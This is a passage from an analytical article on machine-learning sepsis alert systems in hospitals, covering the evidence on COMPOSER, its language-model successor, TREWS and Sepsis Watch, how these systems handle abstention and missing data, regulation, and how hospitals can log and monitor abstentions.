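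COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse said they would notify a doctor. For a typical 80-year-old man, the estimated time from triage to antibiotics was 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. This is weak evidence that the alert caused the faster treatment, because nurses probably notified doctors about the patients who looked most clearly infected.

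The number of alerts also seems small for an effect of this size. The departments saw about 240 septic patients a month. In earlier tests at the same sensitivity, 20.1% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct. If that rate held in live use, about 47 alerts a month were for septic patients, or one septic patient in five. Mortality among patients with an alert would then have to fall by nearly 10 percentage points to lower mortality among all septic patients by 1.9 points. The alerts may have been more accurate than in the earlier tests, or the training and feedback that came with them may have made staff more watchful for sepsis in general, as Boussina and colleagues suggest.

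The definition of sepsis could also have affected the result. Patients counted as septic only if they had a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so if the alerts led doctors to treat more borderline cases, the later group would have included more patients with milder illness. The number of septic patients did rise from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but organ failure scores and lactate levels at onset were almost the same in both periods, which makes this explanation less likely.

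The study was not randomised and had no comparison department running without COMPOSER at the same time. Mortality fell significantly at the "safety net" hospital but not at the other site, a specialist referral centre. Follow-up lasted five months, and Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

The study also didn't test abstention separately, because it compared care with COMPOSER to care without it. The main article doesn't report how many predictions were indeterminate. It describes alerts for scores above the threshold but no message for indeterminate cases. If there was no such message, the model abstained without deferring, and nurses saw the same thing for an indeterminate patient as for a low-risk one.

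### A language model for uncertain scores

COMPOSER's successor sends uncertain cases, those with scores between 0.5 and 0.75, to a language model and alerts directly on higher scores. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* explains how its developers chose this range. They lowered the original alert threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 to catch more cases, but few alarms between 0.5 and 0.75 were correct, and a higher score within that range hardly made an alarm more likely to be correct.

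The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, searches the patient's clinical notes for signs such as fever or low urine output. It checks for each sign three times, and the system takes the majority answer. A separate calculator then ranks severe sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it, such as pulmonary embolism and heart failure, using

P(condition | signs) ∝ P(condition) × Πᵢ P(signᵢ | condition)

The system alerts if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. The developers tuned the probabilities on data from September 2023 and tested the system on later patients. From 1 May 2024 they ran it live in silent mode, so it processed current patients but staff didn't see its alerts. The live results cover 754 visits up to 15 June.

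| Measure | COMPOSER, stored records | With language model, stored records | COMPOSER, live | With language model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

The study reported a large fall in false alarms, but it counted true and false alarms differently. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions. An alert for a non-septic patient counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. Nurses would therefore receive more false alarms than the table shows. The reported sensitivity is also too high, because the study included only patients who scored above 0.5 at least once, so septic patients whose scores stayed lower were not counted as missed.

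The ranking step seems to matter. When the developers asked the language model directly whether a patient had sepsis, sensitivity on the stored records fell to 34.4% and positive predictive value to 35.1%.

The successor also has an explicit rule for missing data. It makes a prediction only if the record contains at least one vital sign and one laboratory result from the past 24 hours, as well as a clinical note. This rule is easy to satisfy, since a sodium result from 23 hours ago would meet the laboratory requirement even if nobody had ever measured lactate.

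### Randomised trials of other sepsis alerts

Boussina and colleagues call for randomised trials at several hospitals. Trials of other sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, describes a Thai trial with 256 septic patients in the alert group and 318 in the control group. The alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. In another randomised study, of 598 patients, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group.

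*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, another 2026 review, includes one randomised study that found lower mortality with sepsis monitoring and another that found no material effect. The first study had only 142 patients. Most research doesn't measure such effects. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies in emergency care measured clinical outcomes in real use.

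These trials compared an alert with usual care. To isolate the effect of abstention, a trial would have to assign some wards to a model with its abstention rule and others to the same model without it.

### TREWS and its clearance

Suchi Saria's research group at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which her company, Bayesian Health, sells. Saria also co-authored the 2017 policy that could alert, stay silent or wait for more data. In a statement quoted by Healthcare Dive, she describes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance of TREWS as the result of more than a decade of work.

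FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor on 30 April 2026. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* overstates the device's novelty, because FDA had already authorised another machine-learning product, Sepsis ImmunoScore. ImmunoScore makes a single prediction when doctors already suspect a patient has sepsis. Bayesian Health (2026) makes the narrower claim that its device is the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance.

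The FDA (2026) documents describe a device that uses 115 items from the patient's record and has one output, a flag reading "Sepsis Risk High". They don't mention abstention, waiting, an uncertainty score, or a message that would distinguish a low-risk patient from one the model couldn't assess. The device may have such features internally, but the documents don't show that the 2017 policy is part of it.

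The summary gives missing data more attention. The company simulated different rates of missing inputs and measured how the gaps, and the values used to fill them, affected the scores and overall performance. The summary doesn't give the results or explain how the device fills gaps. It states that the company has not validated the device for children, maternity patients, people who had surgery in the past 90 minutes or unstable trauma patients. It doesn't state whether the software withholds flags for these groups.

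The clinical validation covered 7,732 visits at four hospitals. The device flagged 185 of 233 septic visits within 24 hours of onset, or 79.4% (95% interval 74.2% to 84.6%), and raised no flag in 89.5% of non-septic visits. The company had set a target in advance that the lower end of the 95% interval should exceed 80% for both rates. The device missed this target for septic visits, but the FDA cleared it on the overall evidence. Of its 1,895 flags, 11.7% were correct, so staff would see between seven and eight false flags for every true one.

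Evidence on patients comes mainly from a 2022 study at five hospitals. According to CIDRAP, septic patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts. The comparison is between alerts that received different responses, rather than between hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may respond more readily when the ward is quiet or the diagnosis is clear, and either could affect survival.

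### Sepsis Watch and Pacmed's discharge tool

Duke University Hospital began using its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, in November 2018. The research version, described in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, used Futoma and colleagues' combination of a Gaussian process and a recurrent network. But Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that the first live version left out the Gaussian process to save engineering effort. They say performance fell only minimally but give no figures.

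The decision somewhat supports the argument that a network doesn't need a Gaussian process if it has information about which tests staff ordered. The model's inputs included, for example, whether staff had measured lactate. However, the live version's predictions could no longer reflect uncertainty about missing values. Sendak and colleagues describe no abstention rule and don't explain how the live version filled in those values.

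Sepsis Watch relied on people to resolve doubtful cases. A specialist nurse reviewed high-risk patients on a tablet and telephoned the emergency doctor, who had to confirm sepsis before the patient moved to the treatment list. The hospital chose the threshold partly so that one nurse would receive no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. An early version let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, but the next version kept every patient visible.

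The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says that compliance with the three-hour sepsis bundle has doubled since the launch, but that figure alone doesn't separate the model's effect from that of the new nursing workflow. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model in the emergency departments of another health system. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. The model still ranked patients well, but these results don't show whether it could identify patients it should decline to assess.

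Pacmed, a Dutch company, offers a tool that helps doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care. Zadorozhny and colleagues tested methods for detecting unfamiliar patients on a similar task in Amsterdam, but their results do not show whether Pacmed's tool abstains or how it handles missing data.

### What US and EU rules require

FDA's clearance letter for TREWS obliges the manufacturer to control and document design changes, correct faults and report adverse events related to the device. The manufacturer also has a plan to monitor performance after sale, investigate any decline and inform users. Neither the letter nor the summary sets a maximum share of missing inputs or requires the device to abstain.

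A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make specified changes without a new application. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that the agency authorised no such plan for TREWS, so a change to the algorithm or its threshold may need another review. Duke worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device.

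In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act, as adopted in June 2024, adds duties for medical AI that needs outside assessment, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Manufacturers will have to state the system's accuracy and known limitations, specify its input data where appropriate, enable human oversight and make the system log events automatically. Hospitals will have to monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months. Neither law limits how many laboratory results may be missing or how often a model may abstain, so the manufacturer and the hospital decide both.

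### A log of every abstention

A hospital can start with a silent trial. In San Diego, doctors reviewed COMPOSER's outputs in real time, and the developers adjusted the algorithm in response. Duke ran Sepsis Watch silently for three months, corrected differences in data formats and had clinical leaders review 50 high-risk cases. These reviews concentrated on alerts. If a model can abstain, reviewers should also examine samples of deferred patients and patients with low scores.

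The trial has to last long enough to collect outcomes. If a hospital sees 1,000 patients a week and the model abstains on 2% of them because they are unfamiliar, the hospital will have about 260 such patients after three months. If 13 of them have the event, the observed risk is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%.

From the start of the silent trial, the system should log every abstention. An entry for the patient with the old lactate result, once the system is live, might look like this:

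| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and unit | 03:00, emergency department |
| Reason | Thin record: last lactate 12 hours old |
| Risk estimate withheld | 4% |
| Unfamiliarity | 60th percentile of familiar patients |
| Message | To bedside nurse, 03:02 |
| Response | New lactate of 6.0, 03:40 |
| Next prediction | 35%, 04:00 |
| Outcome | Septic shock, 09:00 |

The hospital can later use the withheld estimate to check whether the model would have been wrong, and the response time to check whether anybody acted on the deferral.

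The hospital also needs to log the hours when the model predicts and the hours when it fails to run. Otherwise a server crash would look like an improvement, because it would produce no abstentions. Several hours of abstention for the same reason should count as one episode, so that a single patient with a missing test doesn't dominate the figures.

Every week, the hospital can compare abstention rates by reason, unit and patient group with the usual rates. Suppose the model normally abstains on 8% of 1,000 weekly patients because their records contain too little data. The weekly rate would nearly always stay between about 5.4% and 10.6% if it varied only by chance (three standard errors either side), so a rate outside that range deserves investigation. For a unit with 50 patients a week, the upper limit would be nearly 20%, so it would be better to combine several weeks. Checking many rates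 also produces false warnings, about five or six a year under this rule with ten units and four reasons.

### How three changes would appear

In an invented example, the same hospital experiences three different changes:

| Share of patients | Usual | Laboratory interface fails | New test-ordering policy | Transplant service opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention for a thin record | 8% | 45% | 4% | 8% |
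| Abstention for an unfamiliar patient | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Lactate result in the last six hours | 40% | 0% | 60% | 42% |
| Where and when it appears | | All units, within hours | All units, from the policy's start date | Mostly one unit, from its opening |

When the laboratory interface fails, results stop reaching the model while staff are still taking samples. Abstentions rise as the existing results age. If the system fills gaps with normal values and has no age limit for old results, the abstention rate won't change, and the model will give falsely low risks. The hospital therefore needs to count incoming results as well as abstentions. If it normally receives six lactate results an hour, the chance of receiving none in two hours with the interface working is about 6 in a million.

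San Diego's dashboard tracks the median value of every input, which might not reveal that the data have stopped updating if old values remain. Duke's tracks daily and weekly counts as well as averages. Duke recorded one such interruption during its six-month pilot. The remedy is to repair the connection and tell staff that scores are unavailable. Recalibrating the model to the faulty data would make the model worse once updates resumed.

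A new test-ordering policy can reduce the number of thin records, so the log shows fewer abstentions and appears to improve. But a correction fitted to the old group of thin records may now overstate the risk, as in the earlier recalibration example. An unexpected fall in abstentions should trigger a calibration check, just as a rise does.

When the transplant service opens, the model starts receiving data from patients on drugs that suppress the immune system, and the number of abstentions due to unfamiliar patients triples. Clinicians should review these cases and compare the withheld estimates with outcomes. If the estimates are poor, the hospital can exclude transplant patients with a written rule until the developers have enough data to retrain the model. The detector may also miss a new population, as happened with most patient groups in the tests by Ulmer and colleagues. Weekly counts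 of patients by age, diagnosis and source of admission provide a second check.

A mismatch between predicted and observed outcomes should trigger recalibration even when the abstention rate is stable. If the model's risks add up to 50 expected events in a month and 70 occur, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. UC San Diego Health checked COMPOSER's sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks and planned to retrain it if either fell below a set limit. Neither measure tests calibration directly, so hospitals using a model that abstains should also compare expected and observed events, separately for answered and deferred patients.

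Treatment complicates these checks. Sendak and colleagues warn that Sepsis Watch may prompt treatment for patients who then never develop sepsis. A model retrained on those records could underestimate the risk for similar patients. The log must therefore record what staff did after each message, and clinicians should review a sample of treated patients before the hospital changes the model.
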